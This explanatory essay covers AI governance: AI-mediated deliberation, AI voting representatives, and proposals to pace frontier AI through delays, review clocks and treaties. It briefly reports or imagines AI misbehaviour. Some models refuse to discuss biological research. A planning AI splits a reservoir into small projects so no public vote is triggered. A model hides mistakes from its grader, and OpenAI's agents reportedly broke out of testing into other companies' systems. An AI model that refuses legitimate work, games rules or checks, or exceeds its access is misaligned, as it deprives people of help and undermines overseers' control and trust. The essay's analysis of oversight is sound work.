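Flood control on the Mississippi is a civilian example of a rule that someone is responsible for applying. In 1928 Congress approved a plan to protect the town of Cairo, Illinois, and the levees around it by letting the river flood farmland in Missouri when the water rose too high. The government bought the right to flood the land. On 2 May 2011, with the river above 61 feet at Cairo, Major General Michael Walsh ordered engineers to blow up a levee, flooding about 130,000 acres. Missouri had sued to prevent this and lost. Congress had decided 83 years earlier who would bear the loss, so Walsh only had to judge whether it was time to carry out the plan.

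Walsh had several days, good measurements and the authority to refuse. An owner without these only gives people someone to blame. Devitt calls soldiers in that position "cooked apples", because a complex system left them too small a part in a decision to fairly answer for it. An owner also doesn't speak for the public. When a case falls outside the rule, the owner's judgment replaces the legislature's, though people at least know whose judgment it was.

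### How the Habermas Machine drafts a compromise

If a rule runs out, the public could in principle decide the new case itself, provided it could deliberate quickly enough. The best-known attempt to help it do so is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built at Google DeepMind. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works as follows:

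1. About five people each spend five minutes writing down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts that the group will see.
5. The group ranks those drafts, and each person writes a critique of the winner.
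6. The system produces new drafts that take account of the critiques. The group ranks these too, then chooses between the old winner and the new one.

Steps 3 and 4 are a simulated election, and its voting rule helps explain why compromises do well. Suppose five people rank three drafts, which propose lowering the voting age, keeping it at 18, and trying 16 in local elections first. Two people prefer lowering the age, then the trial, then keeping it at 18. Two others have the reverse order, and the fifth puts the trial first. The trial is only one person's favourite, but it wins because it beats each of the other drafts three votes to two. If three of the five had put lowering the age first, that draft would have won however much the other two disliked it.

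The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, trained one member of each to write group statements and offered that person a bonus for popular ones. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateur mediators. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

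People's positions moved closer together after a mediated discussion, but not after they exchanged views directly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI mediator gave minority views their proportional weight at first and more than that after the critiques.

The machine writes a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes. But a full round takes about 15 minutes because people have to read, write and rank. In that time, a coding agent that works for 45 seconds per turn would complete 20 turns. *Habermolt* (2026) notes more generally that such tools speed up the mediator without reducing the demands on participants.

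Participants also have to learn about the subject first. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine gives them no information and relies on what they already know. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and officials took 20 years to settle on a fairer way of allocating donated kidneys. Drafting a statement presumably took up little of that time.

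Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, suspect that popular statements may be vague enough to hide a disagreement. Agreeing on a sentence about the voting age does not require a group to give anything up, and Lazar and Manuali expect people to be less accommodating when they have something to lose.

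### From stated views to unstated ones

People in the Habermas Machine experiments saw the leading drafts and could reject them. *Generative social choice*, a method from Sara Fish and colleagues, relies more on prediction. As Lazar and Manuali explain it, people first answer questions about their views and values. A language model then writes new statements and predicts how much each person would support them, including those the person has never seen. The method selects a short list of statements that represents the whole population.

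Its standard of fairness is proportional. If five statements have to represent 100 people, any 20 who strongly agree on something have a claim to one of the five. Of the people shown their assigned statements on abortion policy, 84% said that the statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". That is impressive on such a divisive subject, but about one person in six had a poorer match, and people may expect a closer match from a statement that will become law.

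In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes a direct democracy in which every citizen has an AI agent that knows their opinions and votes for them on every bill. Citizens could step in at any time, but in practice most would rarely do so. Lavi acknowledges that someone could manipulate the agents, and that only leaders willing to give up power would introduce them. On privacy, Lavi argues less convincingly that people care less than they used to about keeping their politics secret, and would have less to fear where power is widely shared. But a secret ballot also protects people from their employers and relatives, who might want to see what the agent knows.

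### The November 2026 study of AI representatives

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested such agents on 746 Americans. Each participant helped to divide a budget for AI safety among four priorities, and did so in three ways:

| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued with four AI agents that played other citizens | 7.6 |
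| AI representative | Gave an interview to an agent, which then argued on the participant's behalf | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI system, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that the representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a longer questionnaire. On the simple ratings in the table, the representatives closed only about half of the satisfaction gap. No participant deliberated with another person, so the study measures how people felt about the process and not whether the agents would reach the same budget as a room of citizens.

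Before they involved real people, the researchers ran thousands of discussions between agents for invented citizens, which exposed several faults:

- The agents agreed too easily. They held 1,000 discussions on how to govern large groups of AI agents, and every one ended at the earliest possible round.
- An agent's manner changed the result. In 5,947 budget discussions, citizens got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write at length or to be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later also had more influence.
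- The underlying model mattered. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents on any of the other four models, and those on Mistral Large had the least.
- Some agents would not discuss the subject. The researchers had to drop another 53 discussions because models refused to talk about biological research.

These faults undermine political equality. A citizen who can afford a better model, or who knows to ask for a long-winded and stubborn agent, would have more than one vote's worth of influence. Once everybody knew to ask for such an agent, the discussions would probably get longer and worse. Of the real participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation, and one felt that "my agent was steamrolled".

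Limiting how often agents speak, randomizing the speaking order and giving everyone the same model might remove much of the inequality. Anthis and colleagues suggest limits on speaking but have not tested them. They recommend using agents to amplify human participation rather than replace it.

### Representatives that reason from values

*Full-Stack Alignment* criticizes generative social choice because agents that extrapolate from people's old preferences are not accountable and assume that opinions stay the same. The paper proposes representatives that reason from people's values instead. To learn those values, an AI system interviews people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. For example, someone who is asked how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion may begin by quoting the Bible, then decide on reflection that she should be able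 to consult mentors she trusts.

Participants then judge whether a person who moves from one such value to another has become wiser, and the system combines their judgments into a *moral graph*. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win. An AI representative with such a graph could, in principle, respond to an unforeseen plan, bargain with a company's AI in real time and give reasons that people could check afterwards.

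The proposal is still mostly theoretical, and a lot depends on the interview. If someone believes that abortion is wrong, the moral graph may record only a wish for good advice. The graph may then seem to show common ground because the interviewer left out what people disagreed about.

### Testing both on a river region

Suppose a region of a million people uses an AI system to operate its floodgates and plan its flood defences. During a flood, the system may have twenty minutes to choose which land to sacrifice. Its plans also include a reservoir that would displace 400 households.

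Advance authorisation suits the floodgates. Over a winter, the region can debate which fields to flood first, pay their owners, set the water level that opens the gates, and put a duty engineer in charge. The authorisation can expire before the next flood season. If 3,000 people are camping on those fields for a music festival, the rule will be wrong, but twenty minutes is long enough for the system to phone the engineer, provided someone has set it to call when people are on the fields. A million AI representatives could report within seconds that residents would rather flood an empty warehouse, but the engineer would probably know that already.

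The same approach works less well for the reservoir. Suppose the regional council requires a public vote on any project that displaces more than 50 households, and the AI system plans the reservoir as ten projects that displace 40 each. Whether this counts as one project or ten is a matter of interpretation. If the council lets the system decide, the public loses its vote without anyone breaking the rule.

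AI representatives might not protect those households either. Four hundred households are about 1,000 people, or 0.1% of the region's population. If everyone downstream gains from the reservoir, a majority of agents will approve it. Under generative social choice with five statements, a group would need 200,000 members to be entitled to one of them. Representatives that reason from values might do better, because the people downstream may also believe that nobody should lose a home without a hearing. But that belief is a reason to hold an actual hearing rather than have an agent imagine one.

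The reservoir doesn't need a decision at machine speed either, since it will take years to build. *Full-Stack Alignment* shows why representatives must be fast with a similar example, in which a powerful company's AI obtains permits for a project before the many people it displaces can respond. But permits come from a public office, which could wait three months before issuing them. The households and the towns downstream could use those months to negotiate, perhaps in small groups with an AI mediator. *What would it take to slow consequential decisions on purpose?* covers the drawbacks of waiting.

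### Does a correct prediction count as a choice?

Suppose the region's agents correctly predict that 60% of residents would approve the reservoir. It is disputed whether the residents have then approved it.

Medical practice offers some support for treating an AI's prediction of what people want as their decision. When an unconscious patient has left no directive, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predict this correctly only about two thirds of the time, yet hospitals still rely on them. Politicians also guess what voters want, and Lazar and Manuali grant that a good AI agent could follow a person's views more faithfully than many politicians do. If a company would otherwise decide alone, even an imperfect prediction gives the public some influence.

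But doctors ask relatives only because they cannot ask the patient, whereas citizens are awake and can answer for themselves. If an estate agent correctly predicts that you would accept £300,000 for your house, you have still not sold it. Your agreement has an effect that a prediction of it cannot have, and the same seems true of a public's agreement to be governed in a certain way.

Lazar and Manuali add a practical objection about the losing side. Anyone can understand a majority vote, so the losers have a reason to accept it even if they hate the result. But they cannot inspect how a language model reached its verdict, and another run might produce a different one. They also cannot be sure that nobody tampered with the model, which people would have strong reason to do when the stakes are high.

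Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a public has no single will for AI to predict that exists before and apart from the procedures for finding it. An AI summary of opinion can therefore help people see where they might go, but it should not bind anyone. The November 2026 study gives this some support. Participants changed an average of 15.4 percentage points of their own budget after a direct discussion. Some of that change may be ordinary inconsistency, which the study could not measure because it had no group that answered twice without a discussion. But if discussion changes what people want, a forecast based on an earlier interview may miss the view they would have reached.

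Citizens could answer part of this objection by voting beforehand to let the agents act for them. The agents' decisions would then rest on a real choice, as a parliament's do. But that vote is itself an advance authorisation, and like any other it can't anticipate every question. When an agent meets a question its owner never discussed, the model supplies an answer shaped by the company that trained it. Citizens would therefore need the same protections as with any other rule set in advance, including an end date, someone accountable for the system and an easy way to withdraw.

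Even then, letting AI representatives make binding decisions seems justified only where people can easily undo them. A region might let the representatives choose this week's temporary bus routes and ask residents about the routes next month, but it should not let the representatives demolish 400 homes based on a forecast.

### When every agent has the same bias

A million agents that run on the same model can all be wrong in the same direction, so their mistakes may not cancel out the way independent mistakes would.

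Suppose 490,000 of the region's residents support the reservoir and 510,000 oppose it. If the agents misread 10% of each side, they cast 492,000 votes in favour, of which 441,000 are correct and 51,000 are mistaken, and the reservoir still loses. Now suppose the model is slightly biased towards construction, so the agents misread only 4% of supporters but still misread 10% of opponents. They then cast 521,400 votes in favour, of which 470,400 are correct and 51,000 are mistaken, and the reservoir wins.

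The agents in the second case represent individuals more accurately, with about 93% of their votes correct instead of 90%, but they get the collective decision wrong. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a more accurate representative that made elections less reliable.

Some evidence suggests that such leanings exist and can grow. Anthis and colleagues cite research by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own views as they debated. They also cite Ashery and colleagues, who found that groups of agents can develop collective biases that no individual agent has. Lazar and Manuali doubt that agents would think as differently as the citizens they represent, and a public that thinks alike is less likely to notice its mistakes.

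Using several models would make a shared bias less likely, but some citizens would then have more influential agents than others. A better check is to survey a random sample of 4,000 residents, which would measure support to within about 1.6 percentage points, enough to expose the three-point error in the example. A region that has time to do this before a decision has little need for the agents. After an urgent decision, it could survey residents about what they would have wanted and suspend the agents if the answers did not match what the agents chose.

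## What would it take to slow consequential decisions on purpose?

A survey taken before a decision is useful only if somebody keeps the decision open until the answers are in. Legal systems have many rules that delay decisions. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (2007), the American law professors Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner examined such rules and argued that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, and that delay can restrain legislators who would otherwise serve their own interests or act in the heat of the moment.

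### How laws use delay

If the US Congress votes to change its own pay, the change takes effect only after the next House election, so voters can first remove members who were too generous to themselves. Second chambers guard more against haste than against self-interest. In Britain, the House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, after which the elected House of Commons can pass them without the Lords' consent.

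American agencies have to follow a procedure called notice and comment. They publish a draft rule, invite the public to comment, answer the important comments and then normally wait another 30 days before the final rule takes effect. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, which gives officials a reason to read the comments. But the law lets agencies skip the procedure for "good cause", and they often do. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies published about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first proposing them.

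Some delays work even if nobody does anything in the meantime. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated in 2017 that American laws making people wait a few days for a gun reduced gun homicides by about 17%, presumably because some buyers calmed down. A company that has planned a training run for months will not change its mind just because it has to wait two weeks, so a delay in AI has to give somebody time to find something out or prepare.

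Merger control is a closer model. American companies could once merge first, and the government had to sue afterwards. In 1957 it sued to undo El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of another pipeline company, and the case took 17 years. Since 1976, companies planning a large merger have had to notify two federal agencies and wait before completing it, so the agencies can review the merger while it is still easy to stop.

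### The parts of a workable delay

The merger rule has six parts, and it would fail without any one of them:

- The trigger is mainly the value of the deal, which is fairly easy to check. If the rule applied only to mergers that harm competition, each company would decide for itself whether it had to wait.
- The action held is the completion of the merger. Companies may go on planning, but they may not combine their businesses.
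- The two agencies hold the stop during the waiting period, and they need a court to block the merger for longer.
- The wait usually lasts 30 days, or longer if the agencies ask for more documents. With no limit, an agency could kill a merger by doing nothing.
- Compliance is easy to verify because a completed merger is hard to hide. Companies that complete one early face fines of more than $50,000 a day.
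- During the wait, the agencies read internal documents and question customers and competitors. Otherwise the same merger would simply happen a month later.

Somebody also has to settle what happens if the time runs out before anyone has decided. A merger may then go ahead, but a new drug stays off the market until the regulator approves it. A slow public body can therefore still lose its choice under the merger rule, only 30 days later, while under the drug rule it keeps that choice however long it takes.

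### What the AI proposals would hold back

The most sweeping proposals would prohibit a whole kind of AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and until the public strongly supported building it.

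A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to put such a ban into practice. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². The upper limit is strict, because training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, had already taken about four times as many operations.

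Other proposals would slow AI development without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published three essays in 2026, each asking for more than the last. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory testing of powerful models by outside experts and for government power to block a release. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the whole industry to slow the pace at which it improves models' capabilities. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for a law, including a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

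The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down. Its name may suggest more, but it does not ask anyone to slow down now, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. All 1,224 signatories are employees of leading AI companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they include senior executives, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Only a minority of staff signed, though others may share the view. A rough count based on LinkedIn figures put the share at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

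On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on AI companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with terms that outsiders can verify. The five state legislators, from New York, Illinois and California, had sponsored their states' AI safety laws. They appealed to the companies because AI's progress is "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". They said an agreement between companies would not replace legislation, but in the meantime they were asking the companies to set their own pace.

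The White House preferred voluntary promises. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on 29 September on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

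*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, though that may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. None of the main bills was law by early December. The three broadest would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to the magazine Reason.

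The table compares the main proposals, along with one from Rosenbacke and colleagues that comes up again below.

| Proposal | Trigger | What has to wait | Who holds the stop | How long | Verification | Work during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025 | Work towards superintelligence | Its development | Not named | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | Not specified | Not specified |
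| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, or research towards superintelligence | The training or research | A council led by the US and China | Possibly decades | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews with researchers | Research on making AI safe; preparing for unemployment and misuse |
| Amodei, June 2026 | A model above a set amount of computing | Its release | Government | Until it meets safety standards | Tests by approved outsiders | Testing for four kinds of risk |
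| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open | Tools still to be developed | Developing those tools |
| Bores and colleagues, September 2026 | None; start at once | The race for more capable systems | The companies jointly | Until safety work is demonstrably ahead | Independent third parties | Safety research |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Progress faster than safety work | Further gains in capability | Companies, then governments | A year or two, ideally | Outside evaluators working inside each company | Safety research and public deliberation |
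| Amodei, November 2026 | A new frontier model | Its use in improving later models | Anthropic for now | 14 days for now; 60 to 90 in the proposed law | Outside evaluators working inside each company | Strengthening safeguards |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act, late 2026 | An advanced or dangerous model | Release; under the SAFE AI Act also faster growth in capabilities | A new federal regulator | Until the regulator allows it | Government evaluations | Evaluation |
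| Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026 | A new generation of models | The next major step, such as training or release | The company at first, later an outside supervisor | Until a review defined in advance is complete | Published review times, later checked by the supervisor | The review |

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and the table supports this. The proposals with a precise trigger mostly hold back a training run or a release. Those that aim to slow progress overall are less specific about when the slowdown would start.

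Rules that apply at release, however precisely defined, do not cover models that a company has trained but not released. OpenAI's agents broke out during internal testing, and Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models. Limits on training take effect earlier, but they become less effective as training methods improve. Historically, developers have needed about two-thirds fewer operations each year than the year before to reach the same capability. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could do after five years what would have taken 3⁵, or 243, times as many at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better methods, though they dislike the idea, because otherwise the limit would have to fall every year until it covered ordinary computers.

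The work people do during a delay matters as much as what triggers it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, so a year's delay would teach researchers more now.

### A 14-day speed limit

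Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). The delay is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next one even faster.

Suppose a company needs *b* days to build each generation and then has to wait *w* days before the new model can help. If nothing useful happens during the wait, the company can complete at most

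365 / (*b* + *w*)

generations a year.

| Days to build a generation | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 3.8 |

At two generations a year, the 14-day wait hardly matters. It becomes important only if AI makes building very fast, and then it limits the company to about 26 generations a year. A 90-day wait would limit it to four. A fixed wait is a sensible way to slow a runaway process because it has more effect as the process speeds up. But 26 generations a year is far too many for any legislature to follow, and probably for most evaluators.

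The formula also overstates the effect, because the previous model can keep working during the wait. It counts generations without measuring how much each improves on the last, so a company could respond by making fewer, larger improvements. The wording would also matter a lot. If an engineer used the new model on the fifth day to fix a fault in the training software, someone would have to decide whether that counts as improving the next model.

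### Time to build and time to check

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish two numbers for every new generation of models. *Time to build* runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review with a scope set in advance. The review covers what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

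They chose "check" over "understand" because a review can end, while understanding may never be complete. Setting the review's contents beforehand also stops the company from moving the pass mark to fit the results. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for the same reason.

The two numbers are meant to show *review debt*, which a company builds up when it trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the last one's important uncertainties, incidents and new abilities.

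Suppose a company builds an AI model in 120 days and immediately starts the next. One team reviews the models one at a time, taking 150 days for each. The table shows how long each finished model goes without a complete review, first if the building time stays at 120 days and then if AI help cuts it by about a quarter with each generation, to 90, 68 and 51 days.

| Generation | Review complete on day | Steady pace: model ready on day | Days without a complete review | Accelerating pace: model ready on day | Days without a complete review |
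|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 120 | 150 | 120 | 150 |
| 2 | 420 | 240 | 180 | 210 | 210 |
| 3 | 570 | 360 | 210 | 278 | 292 |
| 4 | 720 | 480 | 240 | 329 | 391 |

At the steady pace, the gap grows by 30 days with each generation, the difference between the two clocks. If building takes *b* days and checking takes *c*, with *c* longer than *b*, generation *n* goes without a complete review for

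*c* + (*n* − 1)(*c* − *b*)

days. At the accelerating pace, the fourth model is ready when the team has finished reviewing only the first.

If a second team reviewed alternate generations, the gap would stay at 150 days at the steady pace, even though each review would still take longer than building a model. This supports a caveat from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who do not treat the point where the clocks are equal as a safety threshold. The comparison serves as a warning. At the accelerating pace, even two teams would fall behind from the fourth generation.

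The number of days also doesn't measure how important the reviewers' findings are. They might discover on day 200 that the first model hides mistakes from the program that grades it. By then the second model has been in training for 80 days, perhaps on material that the first one wrote. That finding could matter more than fifty routine questions that are still open.

For this reason each company would also publish a *completion rule*, stating what must be finished before the next major step. A strict rule might forbid training a new generation until the review of the last one is complete. The company in the example would then finish a model every 270 days instead of every 120. A looser rule might let it train one generation while the previous one is under review, but not start another until that review is complete. It would soon settle at one model every 150 days. The choice of rule therefore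 affects the pace far more than publishing the clocks does.

Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that companies will try to manipulate both numbers as soon as they matter. A company could start the building clock late or define the review too narrowly to include the hard questions. They want an outside supervisor to keep the clocks, but until one exists the company would have to time itself. They also grant that a long review can be poor and a short one excellent, so neither number shows that a model is safe. Even with a completion rule, people still have to decide what the rule requires and whether the company has met it.

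They argue mostly by analogy with fifty older devices, such as ship quarantine and trading halts, and describe this evidence as "principles, not proof". Nobody has yet tried the clocks on an AI company. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may gain if the idea spreads. Still, a company could publish both numbers without slowing down or revealing much that is useful to its rivals, and a few years of figures would show whether checking is falling behind.

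### Who can make a company stop

Publishing the clocks would not by itself stop anyone. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

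Rosenbacke and colleagues make nearly the same point. A bank cannot stop its supervisor's pay after a disagreement. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and can finally freeze a product or make the bank raise more capital. Anthropic's evaluators can look and report, but Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay them from a fund shared by all the companies and let them halt training above a set amount of computing, release above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

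Formal powers may not be enough, because a regulator may hesitate to use them. The Swiss regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never its strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI supervisor with the power to stop a training run worth billions would be under similar pressure to take a milder step instead.

### Why a company that wants to slow down may keep racing

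A company that adopted the strict completion rule alone would finish three generations in two years, while a rival with the same building time and no rule would finish six. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same trap that trading firms fell into when they bought faster cables. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each competitor's best choice whatever its rival does.

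But a company that sincerely prefers a slow race is in a slightly different position. Suppose it values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

This company does best if both slow down, so it would slow down if it knew its rival had. But it doesn't know. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability *q*, slowing is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so slowing is better only if *q* is above two thirds.

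Two thirds is harder to reach when there are several rivals. If each of five rivals would slow down with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That is below two thirds, so a company that needs all five to slow down will race, even though it thinks each one is likely to slow down.

Verification gives the company better grounds for believing that its rivals have slowed, which raises *q*. It also makes misplaced trust less harmful, because the company finds out early and can speed up again. If early detection raises the value of slowing alone from 0 to 1.5, the company needs only a one-in-three chance that its rivals will slow, and 59% is well above that.

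If racing alone were worth 5 to the company instead of 3, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. The company would race even against a rival it knew had slowed, so inspectors would not change its choice without a penalty. The penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught would have to be more than 1, the amount the company gains by racing.

People disagree about which of these describes the real companies. Karpf doubts that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can ever line up, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Some evidence points the other way. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into other companies' systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model, and *AI: Dario's 'Pacing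 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January.

So companies can slow down alone, at least a little. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, a rival's time horizon would grow by about 30% in six weeks, which a company in the lead can tolerate. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to mind either. One morning's trading is weak evidence against the view of Rosenbacke and colleagues that investors will not let the companies slow down.

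Longer delays need an agreement, and competition law is an obstacle because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel, whatever its purpose. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Bores and colleagues call for a jointly negotiated framework but do not address this legal problem.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract that, like many treaties, takes effect only after a set number of companies have signed, so that no company risks slowing alone at the start. Because a company could still withdraw later or move the work to another country, the researchers expect that a lasting arrangement would need a law.

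National laws run into the same problem between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Countries that distrust each other can still reach an agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the two Cold War superpowers agreed in 1987 to let each other inspect their missile bases. Chips can be monitored in a somewhat similar way, because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive ones. The draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

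Ideas are much harder to count, so the draft relies on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with the researchers who could make the forbidden advances, probably no more than tens of thousands. That might expose a large secret programme, but it seems less likely to catch six people with a better training method, who could do the most damage to the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could fail if methods improve too much before it starts, and that no government yet has the political will to adopt it.

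### Slowing AI or slowing what people do with it

Amodei wants to slow the development of AI and speed up some of its uses. In the June essay, he argues that AI itself needs stronger regulation, but in fields that AI will accelerate, such as medicine, he worries more that regulators will be too slow. A drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. Amodei wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests, or smaller trials for drugs with large effects.

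These positions are consistent because the two kinds of delay address different problems. Pacing development gives legislatures and safety researchers more time before the next model arrives, but it does not slow the models people already have. A coding agent that can delete hundreds of files a second would be just as fast during a ten-year pause. The draft treaty deliberately leaves most existing uses alone.

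Delaying a particular use of AI can be much narrower than asking AI companies to slow down. A public office can hold a building permit for three months, or a bank can hold large payments ordered by an AI agent until the next morning. If the rule turns out to be a mistake, the office or bank can drop it. But somebody has to write a rule for each use and enforce it wherever people use the system, and users can often find a provider that doesn't follow it. Rules about use also don't cover what happens inside AI companies before any customer is involved.

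Anthropic's 14-day wait falls between the two. It restricts only the use of a finished model for improving its successors, so it slows development without limiting the size of any training run. Customers could in principle have the model on the first day. Hospitals and software firms would lose nothing directly, so this kind of delay is less burdensome than most, though they would wait somewhat longer for future models. *Who gains and who loses when decisions are slowed?* covers how these burdens fall on different people.

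## Who gains and who loses when decisions are slowed?

Hospitals would lose little if they got their next AI model two weeks later. Other delays seriously harm people, and those people seldom decide how long the delay lasts.

### Who benefits from waiting

While a legislature deliberates, the existing rules stay in force, so people who do well under them lose nothing from the delay. In 1955 the US Supreme Court told southern states to desegregate their schools "with all deliberate speed" rather than at once. Many officials used the time to find ways of not complying. Martin Luther King wrote from a Birmingham jail in 1963 that "wait" had almost always meant "never". By the 1963–64 school year, only about 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.

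A limit on training AI models could protect the companies that are already ahead. If a treaty banned large training runs but left existing models in use, their owners could go on selling them while newcomers could not train models to compete. But people with little power can also benefit from present arrangements. A call-centre worker whose employer must wait a year before automating the job gains a year's wages.

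Speed can also benefit a company that acts first, because it creates a new arrangement that every later delay then protects. The objection to delay is therefore strongest when the same party keeps its advantage throughout, and a legislature can often prevent this by deciding what happens in the meantime. For instance, if an agency's AI system has refused someone's housing benefit, the law could require the agency to keep paying until a person has reviewed the case.

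### People who die during the wait

About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently capable AI might prevent many of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery that may kill a patient who would otherwise die of heart disease.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that age so few people die each year that life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

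(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

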